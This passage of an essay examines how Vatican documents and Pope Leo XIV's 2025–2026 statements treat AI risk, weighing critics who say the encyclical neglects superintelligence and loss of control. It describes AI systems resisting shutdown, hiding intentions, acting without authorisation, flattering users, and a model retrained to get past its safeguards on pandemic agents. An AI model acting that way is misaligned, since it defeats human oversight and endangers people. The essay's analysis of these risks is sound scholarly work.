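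A defender of the note could reply that Antiqua et nova never confines the danger to weapons. It says that its list of specific questions is not exhaustive, discusses control over AI models generally in paragraph 45, and in paragraph 103 asks for careful discernment about AI "particularly", and so not only, in military defence. Catholic teaching on threats to everyone's survival also grew out of modern war, and the note quotes the Second Vatican Council's call in 1965 to evaluate war "with an entirely new attitude". By placing AI in the section on war, the dicasteries could draw on some of the Church's strongest language. This explains well why existential risk appears in that section, but the note still gives the engineers at the electricity company no guidance.

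### How large a theoretical risk can be

Calling a risk theoretical describes the evidence for it, not its size. Suppose that some form of misuse is certain to kill ten thousand people, while a runaway system has one chance in a thousand of killing all eight billion. The runaway system will probably never kill anyone, but its expected toll, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, is eight million. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for the idea that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously.

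A defender of the dicasteries could fairly reply that "immediate" and "pressing" refer to timing, and that the dicasteries never wrote that existential risk is small. They are also more moderate than some secular critics. The philosopher Price and the historian Connelly cite a Nature editorial that wanted people to stop discussing an AI doomsday tomorrow while AI poses risks today, whereas the dicasteries want people to attend to both. Finally, the probability in the example is invented, and anyone who may invent probabilities can justify neglecting every present victim to prevent a large enough disaster.

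But the urgency of a danger depends partly on how long it takes to build protection against it. If a town will need a dyke in ten years and building one takes ten years, it has to start now, even if potholes are the more immediate nuisance. People may also misjudge how much time they have. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, a former physics and chemistry teacher who told President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

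*Antiqua et nova* says that AI's future capabilities are unpredictable and treats this as a reason to rely on the clear warnings of history, but it is at least as good a reason to prepare early. Its description of existential risks as "theoretical" is also out of date, since companies have now reported AI agents acting without authorisation, though nothing close to a threat to humanity's survival.

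### One cause for both dangers

Nielsen's argument raises doubt about whether the dicasteries can rank the two dangers at all. He supposes that somebody has built artificial superintelligence, which would outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and could act in the physical world. Such a system would understand nature deeply, and deep understanding can be used for both good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern electronics and medicine, but also nuclear weapons, and Nielsen thinks people could not have had the benefits without the weapons.

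Nielsen then asks whether there might be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to kill most of humanity. The idea that one exists is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World hypothesis. Nobody knows of such a recipe yet, but a superintelligence could speed up its discovery and would greatly reduce the skill and money needed to use it. He therefore sees the fundamental danger as the power that AI confers, whether people or runaway machines wield it.

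Some of his listeners took this to mean that he worried about misuse and dismissed runaway AI. He emphatically denies it. He thinks machines might well escape control, but that treating this as the central question wrongly leads people who find it implausible to dismiss existential risk altogether, and others to concentrate on keeping control and neglect the power itself.

If he is right, ranking misuse above existential risk compares two categories that overlap. "Misuse" describes who causes a harm, and "existential risk" describes how great the harm would be. If a cult used AI to design and spread a deadly virus, that would be both.

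A defender of the dicasteries can answer that they plainly meant to compare malicious people with machines that act dangerously, which is a sensible comparison. Their fear of self-destruction in paragraph 103 also shows that they knew people could end humanity by misusing their power. John Paul II's remark about instruments of unprecedented power is close to Nielsen's own view. The dicasteries seem to have expressed themselves loosely but overlooked less than the objection suggests.

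Nielsen and the dicasteries agree that AI extends human power, but they draw different conclusions from this. The dicasteries focus mainly on the people who will use it. Nielsen worries about that power even if most users mean well and most systems behave well, since a few ill-intentioned users or badly behaved systems would be enough to use a recipe for ruin. He doubts that safeguards will hold, and cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful in making pandemic agents. Nielsen also fears that work on making AI obedient increases the danger, because it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up development. He would rather strengthen governance and defences outside the AI companies. He admits that much of the reasoning on this subject, including his own, rests on simplified models and rules of thumb.

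The two dangers may need different remedies even if they have the same cause. Checking orders for viral genetic material might hinder both a cult and a runaway AI system that needed a laboratory. Banning accounts, as Anthropic did with the spies, works only against people, and only while the company still controls what its model does and for whom. The usual defence against misuse therefore depends on control over AI models, which may diminish according to paragraph 45.

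## Leo XIV's statements of 2025 and his encyclical of 2026

Leo XIV became pope on 8 May 2025, a little over three months after the dicasteries published *Antiqua et nova*. In his first weeks he repeated Francis's view that AI is above all a tool. A year later, in the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, he wrote that AI is not simply a tool, because people build their values into AI systems. That reason has little to do with systems that act beyond anyone's direction, although the statement looks like a break with Francis and carries more authority than Francis's speeches and messages on AI.

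### The first summer

In *Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, two days after his election, Leo XIV (2025) explained why he had chosen his name. Leo XIII had written *Rerum novarum* during the first great industrial revolution, and the new pope thought the Church now faced another one, along with developments in AI that challenge "human dignity, justice and labour". He discussed AI in only one sentence and did not call it a tool or mention its autonomy.

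Leo XIV's comparison of AI with the industrial revolution still shows what he was inclined to worry about. A power loom could injure a weaver, but it did what its owner wanted and stopped when somebody cut the power. The weavers' larger trouble was that they had no share in the mill and little say over their wages, so Leo XIII wrote about fair pay, workers' associations, and the duties of employers and the state. A pope who approaches AI from this history will probably ask first who owns the machines and who loses by them. Those are good questions about the control of people through AI, but cotton mills had no equivalent of the shopkeeper's agent that keeps changing prices after she has told it to stop.

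Leo XIV (2025) most plainly described AI as a tool in *Message of Pope Leo XIV to participants in the Second Annual Conference*, signed on 17 June and addressed to a Rome conference on AI, ethics and corporate governance. He called AI an exceptional product of human genius but "above all else a tool", a phrase he took from Francis's G7 address. He added that tools point to the intelligence of the people who made them and draw "much of their ethical force" from the intentions of those who use them.

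The word "much" allows for something else, which Leo did not name. Francis had identified it in the written address as the machine's capacity to make choices independent of its user. Leo quoted the address a second time in the same message, on the fading sense of what is human, so whoever drafted the message was working from more than the address's opening lines. Like *Antiqua et nova*, the message omits Francis's prediction that users and programmers would not fully control the good use of AI.

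In the June message, Leo warned of misuse for selfish gain or to stir up conflict. He was also concerned about what AI might do to children's intellectual and neurological development, which fits the tool view less well. Suppose a boy lets a chatbot write all his essays and never learns to build an argument. He meant no harm, and perhaps the chatbot's maker didn't either. The harm comes from ordinary use of a product that works, and intentions explain very little of it. This suggests that Leo's definition of a tool was already too narrow to cover his own concerns.

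On 21 June he raised AI with members of parliament from many countries and again described it as a tool that should serve people without diminishing or replacing them.

On 10 July, Leo XIV sent a message to AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva, signed on his behalf by his secretary of state, Cardinal Pietro Parolin. *Message of the Holy Father* (Leo XIV, 2025) describes AI differently. It never calls AI a tool, and it describes AI as becoming capable of "adapting autonomously to many situations" by making "purely technical algorithmic choices".

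Both parts of this description come from the G7 address, where Francis said that AI can adapt autonomously and that machines make technical choices while people decide. Parolin combines them, so that AI's autonomy consists only of technical choices. This is a fair account of autonomy in the modest sense, since it implies no will. The consequences he draws concern values, duties and regulation, and he asks for clear consciences and for human responsibility to grow with the technology. He doesn't raise the possibility that a system which adapts by itself might become harder to direct, although *Antiqua et nova* had raised it in January.

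The dicasteries wrote in the note that AI cannot *currently* replicate moral discernment, but Parolin left out "currently" in the July message, which makes the claim firmer. The firmer claim fits better with the note's general argument that no improvement in performance would turn a machine into a moral agent. It is riskier as a prediction about behaviour, because a program might come to give the same advice as a wise person without judging as she does, and a bank applicant would see only the advice.

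The July message places responsibility first on those who "develop, manage and oversee" AI systems, then on users, much as the dicasteries had. It names few specific harms. It mentions the roughly 2.6 billion people who still lack access to communication technology, and it lists the military among the areas that AI is transforming. It mainly calls for coordinated local and global governance based on a shared recognition of human dignity.

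### The autumn: builders, confidence and war

On 7 November, the Holy See (2025) published Leo's message to the Builders AI Forum, a forum for people who build AI products for the Church. He was interested in both what AI can do and "who we are becoming through the technologies we build". He wrote that innovation could be a way of sharing in God's act of creation, and that it carries moral weight because every design choice expresses a vision of humanity.

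USCCB's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* reports that a Jesuit, David Nazar, read the message aloud at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. Leo's examples included algorithms for Catholic schools, tools for compassionate health care, and platforms that tell the Christian story. Here "tools" simply means products. The more important idea is that design choices make the builder's view of people part of the product. Leo later used much the same idea to explain why AI is more than a tool.

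On 5 December, Leo spoke to a conference on AI and care for our common home, Francis's name for the earth. He asked how people could make AI serve the common good instead of gathering wealth and power into a few hands. He again expressed concern for the freedom and inner life of the young, and he wanted them to use AI tools with their own intelligence. He also wanted to restore their confidence that people can guide the development of technology. He thought the idea that its path is inevitable was weakening that confidence.

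People can lose control of AI by ceasing to believe they can guide it, even if no machine misbehaves. A parliament whose members believe that nothing can be done will pass no laws, and the belief will then look correct. Leo was right to attack it. But confidence in the ability to guide AI is different from the ability itself, which the dicasteries had written may diminish as models learn more independently. In his December speech, Leo encourages people to be confident but doesn't propose how to restore the ability if it has diminished.

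Leo's message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026 was about war and disarmament and included a passage on AI, whereas Francis had devoted his whole peace message to AI two years earlier. Leo wrote that the military use of AI had made armed conflict worse, and that political and military leaders increasingly avoid responsibility as they "delegate" decisions about life and death to machines. He also denounced the large concentrations of private economic and financial interests that push states in this direction.

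In this passage, Leo complains that generals delegate their judgment to machines partly to escape blame. If he is right about the motive, a better machine would make things worse, because an officer could more easily escape blame by citing its good record. The passage also explains that delegation continues even when it is plainly unwise because arms sellers profit from it.

### Why AI is "not simply a tool"

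Leo told the Rome conference that AI was above all else a tool. Eleven months later, in *Magnifica humanitas*, he wrote that technology "is not simply a tool" (paragraph 92) and denied that AI is merely a tool "to be used well" (paragraph 104).

The two statements conflict less than they appear to, since something can be above all a tool without being simply a tool. Leo changed his emphasis on the grounds that AI systems contain values before anybody uses them.

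The video app shows what he means. Its ranking favours clips that keep people watching, so somebody at the company has already decided, at least in practice, that a long evening in front of the screen is better than a short one. The teenager can use the app in moderation and her parents can set a timer, but they can't change what the ranking favours.

This is a strong argument. If values come with the design, then a bishop who wants to protect the family has to talk to the company that makes the AI as well as to the people who use it. Much of the advice that parishes and schools give is about using AI wisely, and it reaches the people with the least influence over the product.

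The idea that AI systems have values built into them was not new. Francis denied in 2020 that these tools are neutral, and Paglia argued the same year that ethics has to begin before a product is finished. The dicasteries wrote that developers build an idea of the human person into a system. Leo gave the idea more authority by putting it in an encyclical, and he drew a sharper conclusion from it. Spadaro observes that the encyclical as a whole does not treat AI as an extra theme attached to Catholic social teaching. If values are part of the machine, social teaching has to judge the design of AI as it judges wages and property.

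Yet Leo's argument still fits the broad form of the tool view. He rejected a narrower version, in which only the user matters. The values in the ranking belong to human beings, since the owner put them there and could have an engineer remove them.

He could also have argued that AI might be more than a tool because it chooses its own steps towards a goal, which is roughly why Francis hesitated over the word "tool" at the G7. The two reasons point to different remedies. If the problem is built-in values, it makes sense to change who builds AI, what they care about, and whom they consult. If the problem is autonomy, people need to limit what a system may do by itself and keep a way of stopping it. The shopkeeper's agent would still be changing her prices by itself even if it came from a company with admirable values and a very diverse staff.

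Leo's reason could be extended further than he took it, because training can give a system tendencies that nobody chose. A customer-service chatbot that learns from customers' ratings may learn to flatter them, since flattered customers give higher ratings. In a sense the company has built in a value, but nobody there wanted it or wrote it down. If paragraph 104 covers values of this kind, it also covers misalignment. Leo would have to accept, for this reading, that designers may not know everything they have built.

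### What the designers do not know

In paragraph 98 of the encyclical, Leo concedes that the people who design AI systems have only a limited understanding of how they work.

Francis and the dicasteries had made similar admissions, and Leo has now put one into an encyclical. It has become one of the firmer points in the Vatican's account of AI, judging by how often it has been repeated and the rank of the documents that contain it. Whether it is true is an engineering question, and most engineers agree with the popes on it.

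People can control something they do not fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, but they could watch its effects and stop it if a patient's stomach bled. Their ignorance was tolerable because a tablet cannot act on its own and each further dose depended on someone taking it. Ignorance is more serious with a system that acts between inspections, particularly if it can influence them.

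The admission matters more when read with paragraph 104. A designer who only partly understands her system can say which values she meant to build in, but she cannot be certain which values it has. This makes it harder to fulfil honestly the Rome Call's duty of explanation, which assumes that a company knows its system's objectives. It also makes it harder to promise honestly that a product reflects Christian or liberal values.

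This seems to be the best argument about misaligned AI that one can build from Leo's premises. Leo does not make it himself, because he calls AI more than a tool on the grounds that values are present in it, rather than because of what a system might do by itself.

In paragraph 99, Leo denies that AI systems understand what they produce. Together with the paragraph before it, this describes a product that its makers partly understand and that does not understand itself. Critics who object that the encyclical omits existential risk and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who spoke at its presentation, are involved in a dispute over whether the denial makes AI sound safer than it is.

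### Alignment with whose morality?

Leo also uses the AI safety term "alignment," which means making a system pursue what its makers or users intend. In paragraph 107, he says alignment is insufficient if a few people set the morality that systems follow.

Leo XIV's objection would still apply if researchers completely solved the technical problem of alignment. If a company's assistant advised a billion people on marriage, money, illness and voting, and applied the company's moral views without error, a few hundred unelected employees in one city would have more influence over what those people consider decent than any parliament or bishop. Among the three meanings of losing control, this is the control of people through AI, and successful alignment would make it more effective.

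The objection is a good one. A Catholic should be uneasy even if the company's employees were all devout Catholics, because in Catholic teaching a person has to form her own conscience and act on it. She can't do that very well if one supplier has quietly settled most of the questions before she asks them.

A researcher might answer that Leo has skipped a step. Somebody must know how to give an AI system a morality before anyone can argue about whose morality it should have. If training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour, neither a few people in a boardroom nor voters worldwide could reliably give the system the morality they chose.

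Leo's wording is compatible with this answer. He calls alignment insufficient, but not useless, and paragraph 107 can be read as asking for alignment and something more. In practice the two problems also make each other worse. A company that keeps its moral choices private will probably keep its failures private too, and outsiders who can't inspect the choices will struggle to discover the failures. A requirement to publish how a system should behave would help with both, because nobody can show that a system departs from its intended behaviour without knowing what was intended.

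But the order in which Leo raises these issues carries some risk. A minister who learns from the encyclical that the problem with alignment is who decides may set up a committee to decide more fairly. That committee would be worthwhile, but it would still need someone to tell it whether the system does what the committee chose.

### A politics that can slow things down

In paragraphs 106 and 107, Leo asks for a politics that can slow things down. This goes further than *Antiqua et nova*, which advises responding to AI's effects as they become clearer. That advice works only while the effects arrive slowly enough for a response.

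The request makes Leo's speech of December 2025 easier to understand. He said then that people lose confidence in their power to guide technology when they believe its path is inevitable. A government that delays something once shows that the path is not inevitable, which should make the next delay easier to imagine.

Waiting also fits the admission that even designers understand their systems only in part, since time is one of the things they need most. A bank that has to wait a year before it lets a new program refuse mortgages can use the year to compare the program's refusals with those of its loan officers, instead of learning the same facts later from people it has refused.

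The wording is about using politics to slow the development and spread of the technology, which is a form of control over companies and states. Stopping a particular AI agent requires another kind of control. Whether slower development affects that depends on what people do with the time they gain.

### What Leo means by "disarmed"

In paragraph 110 of the encyclical, Leo wrote that AI must be "disarmed". He explained the word on 25 May 2026, when he presented the encyclical in person, which was unusual for a pope. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed*, senior Vatican officials, diplomats and journalists filled the Synod Hall. Leo thanked Olah in particular and, on the Church's behalf, accepted Olah's invitation "to walk together".

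In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) admitted that "disarmed" is a strong word and said he chose it to attract attention. He said a disarmed AI would be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

Leo's call to disarm AI is about more than weapons. He had used the language of disarming in a wide sense since his first day as pope, when he greeted the crowd in St Peter's Square with the hope of a peace "unarmed and disarming". Four days later he asked journalists to disarm their words. When he applies the word to AI, he means that people should stop using AI to dominate and exclude each other, as well as to kill. His wording still includes the noun "instrument" and again presents AI as a tool that human ways of thinking turn to bad ends.

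Leo drew a comparison with nuclear disarmament, for which the Church has long worked. He said that every great technical power needs moral discernment and public control, and that AI, like nuclear energy, should serve everyone. The comparison supports his claim that AI is too serious a matter to leave to its owners, since few people would accept a private company's assurance that it was managing nuclear weapons responsibly.

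The comparison is less helpful for understanding what disarming AI would involve. Under an arms treaty, inspectors can visit a base and count the missiles, but nobody can count logics. A government that wanted to comply with paragraph 110 could begin by banning some weapons, but it could not use the word "disarmed" to judge whether the mortgage program or the video app complied.

Leo compared AI with the nuclear bomb but did not use the example of the Chernobyl reactor. In 1986, its operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and a flaw in the control rods caused the reactor's power to surge. The reactor was a civilian machine with no mind, and nobody was using it to dominate or exclude anyone, yet the operators could not stop it by the means its designers had given them. Comparing AI with the reactor as well as the bomb would have given Leo an example of lost control that is consistent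 with his account of machines.

Leo told the audience, "We do not possess technical answers," and said that the Church had no wish to displace those with expertise. It offers wisdom about the human person. This is a reasonable division of labour, and it limits what anybody should conclude from the encyclical. Leo is teaching on his own subject when he writes about conscience or the dignity of workers, but he is relying on the designers of AI systems when he writes that they understand those systems only in part.

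He also told his listeners not to fear AI, but warned that people "cannot be careless with our most powerful technical instruments". He preferred to talk about building, and recalled the floods of 2017 in northern Peru, where he had been a missionary, and the prophet Nehemiah, who gathered a discouraged people to rebuild the walls of Jerusalem. He took from St Paul the advice that each builder should choose carefully how to build. This advice fits the encyclical's argument about values in the design of AI. Applied to AI, it assumes, as Paglia did in 2020, that what designers do at the start largely determines how a system behaves.

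Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* summarized the dangers as deeper inequality, weaker human relationships, concentrated power, and effects on critical thinking and peace. That seems a fair selection from the speech, in which most of the harm comes from what people do with AI or let it do to them.

### Weapons beyond human reach

The exception is Leo's remark that he had heard "very troubling voices" about increasingly autonomous weapons systems that are "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively".

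This is the closest Leo came, in his first year or so of statements on AI, to describing loss of control over a system. It resembles a line in *Antiqua et nova*, where the dicasteries feared that the instruments of war might grow beyond human oversight. But the dicasteries described a danger that might arise if war became easier to wage, while Leo described weapons that people already tell him about.

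Leo XIV's wording is careful. He reported what others had told him and did not vouch for it. He said "practically", which is weaker than saying that nobody can govern these weapons at all. He named no weapon or country. He made the statement in a speech, which has less authority than the encyclical he was presenting.

It is also unclear what Leo meant by "govern". He could have meant that an officer can call a drone back, or that one or more states can make and enforce rules about who may build drones and where they may fly. He called the weapons "increasingly autonomous", which suggests the first meaning, but went on to speak of public control and nuclear disarmament, which suggests the second. Control in one sense doesn't guarantee control in the other. A cheap drone that follows its orders perfectly could be beyond the reach of any treaty because anybody with a workshop can make one, while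 an expensive drone under strict international law might still fail to respond to its crew's commands.

Perhaps he meant both, and listeners would have been right to worry about either, but the remedies differ. For the first, states need a treaty they can verify. For the second, engineers need a reliable way to recall a weapon after launch, possibly while an enemy is jamming its radio, and an army that signed the treaty could still lack one.

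Leo described two more things he had heard while preparing the encyclical. Algorithms can block people's access to health care, work and security on the basis of data distorted by prejudice. He had also "heard the silence" of people who have no voice in decisions that will exclude them. The three reports correspond quite closely to the three meanings of losing control. Weapons may escape human direction, algorithms carry out judgments that institutions have delegated, and people without a voice are under the power of those who decide. Leo didn't separate these cases, and he concluded from all of them that AI needs to be disarmed. This conclusion suits the people without a voice best, since disarming AI would mean the powerful giving up domination. It suits the algorithms fairly well, if an institution wants to stop excluding people. It doesn't suit a weapon that its own crew cannot recall,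 because giving up the wish to dominate would come too late to stop it.

The Vatican retold this part of the speech six weeks later, on 8 July 2026, when Parolin again wrote to the AI for Good summit on the pope's behalf, to introduce a video about the encyclical. *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026) says the encyclical came from listening to scientists, officials, parents and teachers. It was also prompted by accounts of the potential misuse of algorithms and by "the loss of human agency in critical areas", according to the message.

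A footnote cites the address of 25 May, but neither phrase appears there. "Misuse" apparently refers to the algorithms that block people's access to care and work. The word is not quite right, since a hospital that relies on distorted data may intend no harm, and Leo described what such algorithms can do without accusing anyone of abusing them. The loss of human agency presumably refers to the weapons, or to the weapons and the silence together.

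The July message leaves out the weapons and the pope's description of systems almost beyond human reach. It says that people are losing agency in critical areas, a broader and perhaps truer claim, but one that does not refer to any particular machine. The claim applies to a hospital that can no longer fill its night shifts without a scheduling program at least as well as it applies to a drone that does not respond to its crew.

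## Does denying that machines understand hide the danger?

Leo XIV spoke of weapons that people can barely govern, but *Magnifica humanitas* does not mention a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. The mathematician Olle Häggström suspects that this omission comes from Leo's view of what machines are. Someone who thinks AI has no real intelligence may find it hard to imagine AI overpowering the people who made it.

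### The charge against the encyclical

In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Häggström reviewed the encyclical the week it was released and liked much of it. He praised Leo for admitting that designers only partly understand their systems, and for wanting a politics that can slow things down. But he found it bizarre that such a wide-ranging document never discusses the existential risk from a misaligned superintelligence. He fears that readers will take the silence to mean the risk is too remote to deserve attention.

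Häggström finds the "best clue" to the omission in paragraph 99, where Leo denies that AI systems understand what they produce. He thinks it may not be a large step from there to assuming that AI can never challenge humanity's dominance. He presents this only as his belief about Leo's reasons.

Häggström also compares Leo with secular AI ethicists like Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who deny that AI is intelligent and see no existential risk in it. He says they tend to argue that a program that only multiplies matrices cannot be intelligent. He replies that a brain is only atoms bumping into each other, yet it thinks. Leo can reject the comparison with a brain, because Catholics believe that a person also has an immortal soul. Häggström considers that belief mistaken but coherent, and he respects the denial that AI is intelligent more when it comes from a pope.

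The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more certain of the connection in *RTMH*, his point-by-point commentary on the encyclical. He thinks Leo permanently excluded AI, mostly without argument, from the things people have to treat as minds. In his reading, Leo thereby implied that AI will always be a mere tool, and so avoided the whole subject of existential risk. This is at most an implication, because Leo denies in paragraph 104 that AI is merely a tool to be used well. Elsewhere Mowshowitz lists the denial of mind and the failure to consider superintelligence as separate faults, which leaves open whether one caused the other.

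Mowshowitz also quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who calls paragraph 99 an "axiomatic denial of AI cognition". Ball wants the Church to consider what people should do once they are no longer the smartest entities on the planet, but he doesn't want the pope to attribute a soul or feelings to AI.

Shakeel Hashim, the other critic whom Häggström cites as an ally, faults the encyclical for failing to take transformative AI seriously. His article in Transformer, *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), doesn't mention the denial that machines understand. He points to Leo's recommendation of retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, which suits a modest rise in unemployment much better than the widespread replacement of workers that AI companies hope to achieve. He also complains that Leo never discusses AGI or its catastrophic risks, and that parts of the encyclical read like an AI ethics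 paper from 2022.

Hashim then points out that the Vatican had done better before, when *Antiqua et nova* discussed both AGI and catastrophic risk. This weakens Häggström's explanation, because the dicasteries denied machine thought at least as firmly as Leo did and extended the denial to AGI in note 10. They still reported the fear for humanity's survival and wrote that it demands serious attention. So the denial by itself did not stop the Vatican from mentioning the danger, though it may have made the subject easier to drop sixteen months later.

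### What Olah said beside the pope

Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the inside of AI models, spoke at the encyclical's presentation. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) explained that engineers design every part of an airplane but "grow" an AI model from an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech. He agreed with Leo that the results remain mysterious even to the people who train them.

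Olah then said he wanted the Church's help with three questions: the duty to the global poor, the meaning of human flourishing, and the nature of AI models. On the last, he said his team keeps finding things that are "mysterious, even unsettling", including evidence of introspection and internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, satisfaction, fear, grief and unease. He added that he didn't know what this means.

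Leo had written in paragraph 99 that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain, and listeners disagreed about whether Olah had contradicted him. Ball thought he flatly had. Häggström heard a polite hint that the paragraph is wrong. *What did Anthropic cofounder say at the encyclical presentation?* (2026), from the Catholic news site Aleteia, stressed instead that Olah distinguished the questions that belong to scientists from those that belong to religion and philosophy. On that reading, the speech sounds much less like a correction.

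Mowshowitz believes Leo is wrong about AI minds, but he sees no inherent contradiction between Leo and Olah, and he seems right about that. Olah claimed that something in the model plays the role of joy, while Leo denied that there is anyone in the model who feels joy. A Catholic who rejects functionalism, as the dicasteries did, can accept both statements.

The danger a system poses, though, depends more on what its internal states do than on whether it feels them. Suppose a system has an internal state that works like fear, which grows stronger when an operator is about to switch the system off and makes evasive behaviour more likely. The operator has the same problem whether or not the system feels afraid. Olah didn't give this example, and he never raised misalignment or loss of control in his remarks. His remarks are a reason to look more closely at what AI models are, but they provide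 very little evidence about whether those models will stay under control.

### From no understanding to no danger

Neither Leo nor the dicasteries argue that AI is safe because it does not understand. If Häggström and Mowshowitz are right, the reasoning stays in the background. Written out, it would look something like this:

1. Machines do not understand.
2. Only what understands has ends of its own.
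3. What has no ends of its own cannot act against its user.
4. Therefore AI cannot escape control.

The popes and dicasteries commit themselves to these steps in very different degrees:

| Step | Their position | Where they show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No understanding | They assert it | Paragraph 99 of the encyclical; the claim in *Antiqua et nova* that AI cannot think |
| 2. No ends of its own | They suggest it | The claim in *Antiqua et nova* that AI ultimately pursues goals people assigned |
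| 3. No acting against the user | They suggest it at most | The description of AI in *Antiqua et nova* as "responsive to human input" |
| 4. No escape from control | They contradict it | Paragraph 45 of *Antiqua et nova*; Francis's G7 sentence on users and programmers; Leo's remark about weapons |

An author who believed that AI cannot escape control would have had no reason to write any of those passages, though "contradict" is slightly strong for the last row, since control can weaken without failing. The encyclical apparently contains another such passage. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its chapter on war, Leo warns that autonomous weapons are less and less subject to human control.

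A Catholic should probably accept the second step as well as the first. In the tradition of Aquinas, having an end in the full sense means recognising something as good and willing it, which a program that understands nothing cannot do. The inference therefore depends mostly on the claim that something without ends of its own cannot act against its user.

### A chess program and a worm

A woman writes a chess program and loses to it. The program doesn't want to win or know that it is playing. It guards its king and takes her pieces because its calculations give those moves the highest score. In the ordinary sense of the words, it acts against her with every move, so something can act against a person without having goals of its own. She is still in control, because she can close her laptop.

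A program would be harder to control if it treated shutdown as a threat to its score. In his 2024 essay on AI ethics and AI safety, Häggström describes a theory, developed by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, that separates an AI's final goal from the instrumental goals that help it get there. Some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system cannot finish its task if it is switched off, so a capable enough system would have a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever the task was. It would also have reasons to acquire resources and to hide its intentions until it was strong enough. Häggström admits that the theory is not proven like a theorem. If it is even roughly right, a goal that people gave a system could be enough to make it resist them.

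People have already lost control of a much simpler program, in 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He meant it to spread without attracting attention. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, but Morris expected some administrators to make their computers falsely report one, so he programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up until computers at universities and military sites slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

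Morris's worm understood nothing and had no ends of its own. It followed its author's instructions, and he could not call it back.

A defender of the third step could object that the worm did not act *against* Morris, because it had no intentions towards him. This is true if acting against someone means intending to harm him, but then the conclusion doesn't follow, since a thing can escape control without intending anything. If acting against a user means producing effects that the user does not want and cannot stop, the worm is a counterexample. The inference seems to work only when a reader switches from one meaning to the other.

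However, the worm is not an example of a severe loss of control. Programmers at several universities analyzed its code and stopped it within days, because it used a few fixed methods and could not invent new ones. Someone might therefore defend the inference by arguing that a machine without understanding will always, like the worm, be too stupid to defeat a determined response.

Denying that machines understand could hide a danger if a claim about what machines are became a claim about what they can do. Leo doesn't quite make the second claim. He grants that AI often surpasses people in speed and computing power, but adds that this power "remains entirely tied to data processing". That limit doesn't exclude much, because breaking into a bank's computers is also data processing.

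Häggström's argument for existential risk doesn't require machines to understand in Leo's sense. He needs only two premises. The first is that people can build, fairly soon, a machine far superior to humans in the abilities relevant to taking over the world. The second is that its goals may differ from human ones unless people take care. He supports the first by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to match or exceed it. He acknowledges that this assumes a naturalistic worldview, "without which all bets are off".

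A Catholic can reject this argument for very capable machines, because she doesn't believe that evolution alone produced the human intellect. But rejecting it doesn't show that such machines are impossible. To show that, she would have to name an ability that is necessary for taking control and that only a being with a soul can have. Her tradition suggests some abilities that only such a being has, such as loving someone or repenting, but they probably don't include stealing a password or persuading a guard to open a door.

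Leo also lists a body among the things AI lacks, but that lack offers little protection. Häggström argues that a program that only produces text could do harm without hands of its own, contrary to a common view, because it could get people to act for it if it were good enough at deceiving and persuading them.

### The Catholic reply

Defenders of the encyclical can answer that in paragraph 99 Leo was writing about dignity and responsibility, not assessing what machines can do. Like the dicasteries, he does not want people's worth to depend on how well they perform, or companies to shift blame onto their machines. Both dangers grow as machines become more capable, which gives him more reason to deny that they understand.

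The legal scholar Su (2026), in *The Pope’s Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, reads the encyclical as the Church's answer to what makes people human. On her reading, people are human because they are embodied, relational and affective, and have a conscience. This answer sets no limit on what a machine without those traits could do.

*Quo vadis, humanitas?*, a 2026 Vatican text that Leo cites in the encyclical, better supports the reply. According to Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*, it describes AGI as able to replace all "computational and operational aspects" of human intelligence, which leaves the other aspects to human beings. Yet the same passage warns that AGI could have "profound consequences that risk escaping human control". The warning applies where people deliberately weaken or give up parts of their own intelligence, so it concerns dependence more than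 a machine that resists. Still, the passage shows that an author can describe AI as purely functional and also fear for human control.

Denying that machines understand can even be a reason for more alarm. Conscience may stop a person who is about to do something terrible, and Leo writes that AI has none. He also writes that AI can simulate empathy, which would help a system manipulate people. Some philosophers hope that a very intelligent machine would work out that killing people is wrong. Häggström rejects this hope because intelligence does not guarantee good values. Leo's view rules it out more directly, because he denies that machines judge good and evil at all.

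So denying that machines understand does not imply that they are safe, but readers may still draw that conclusion. Carlo Martinucci, a Roman Catholic whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. He expected everyone to focus on paragraph 99 and asked people not to neglect 98, on how little the designers understand. George Weigel quoted 99 at length in an opinion piece for The Washington Post that Mowshowitz mentions. A parish priest who reads there that AI understands nothing may well worry less about the danger. Leo could have prevented this by adding that a machine that understands nothing can still do harm that nobody can stop.

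### Other reasons for the silence

If the denial did not force Leo to leave out superintelligence, something else probably contributed.

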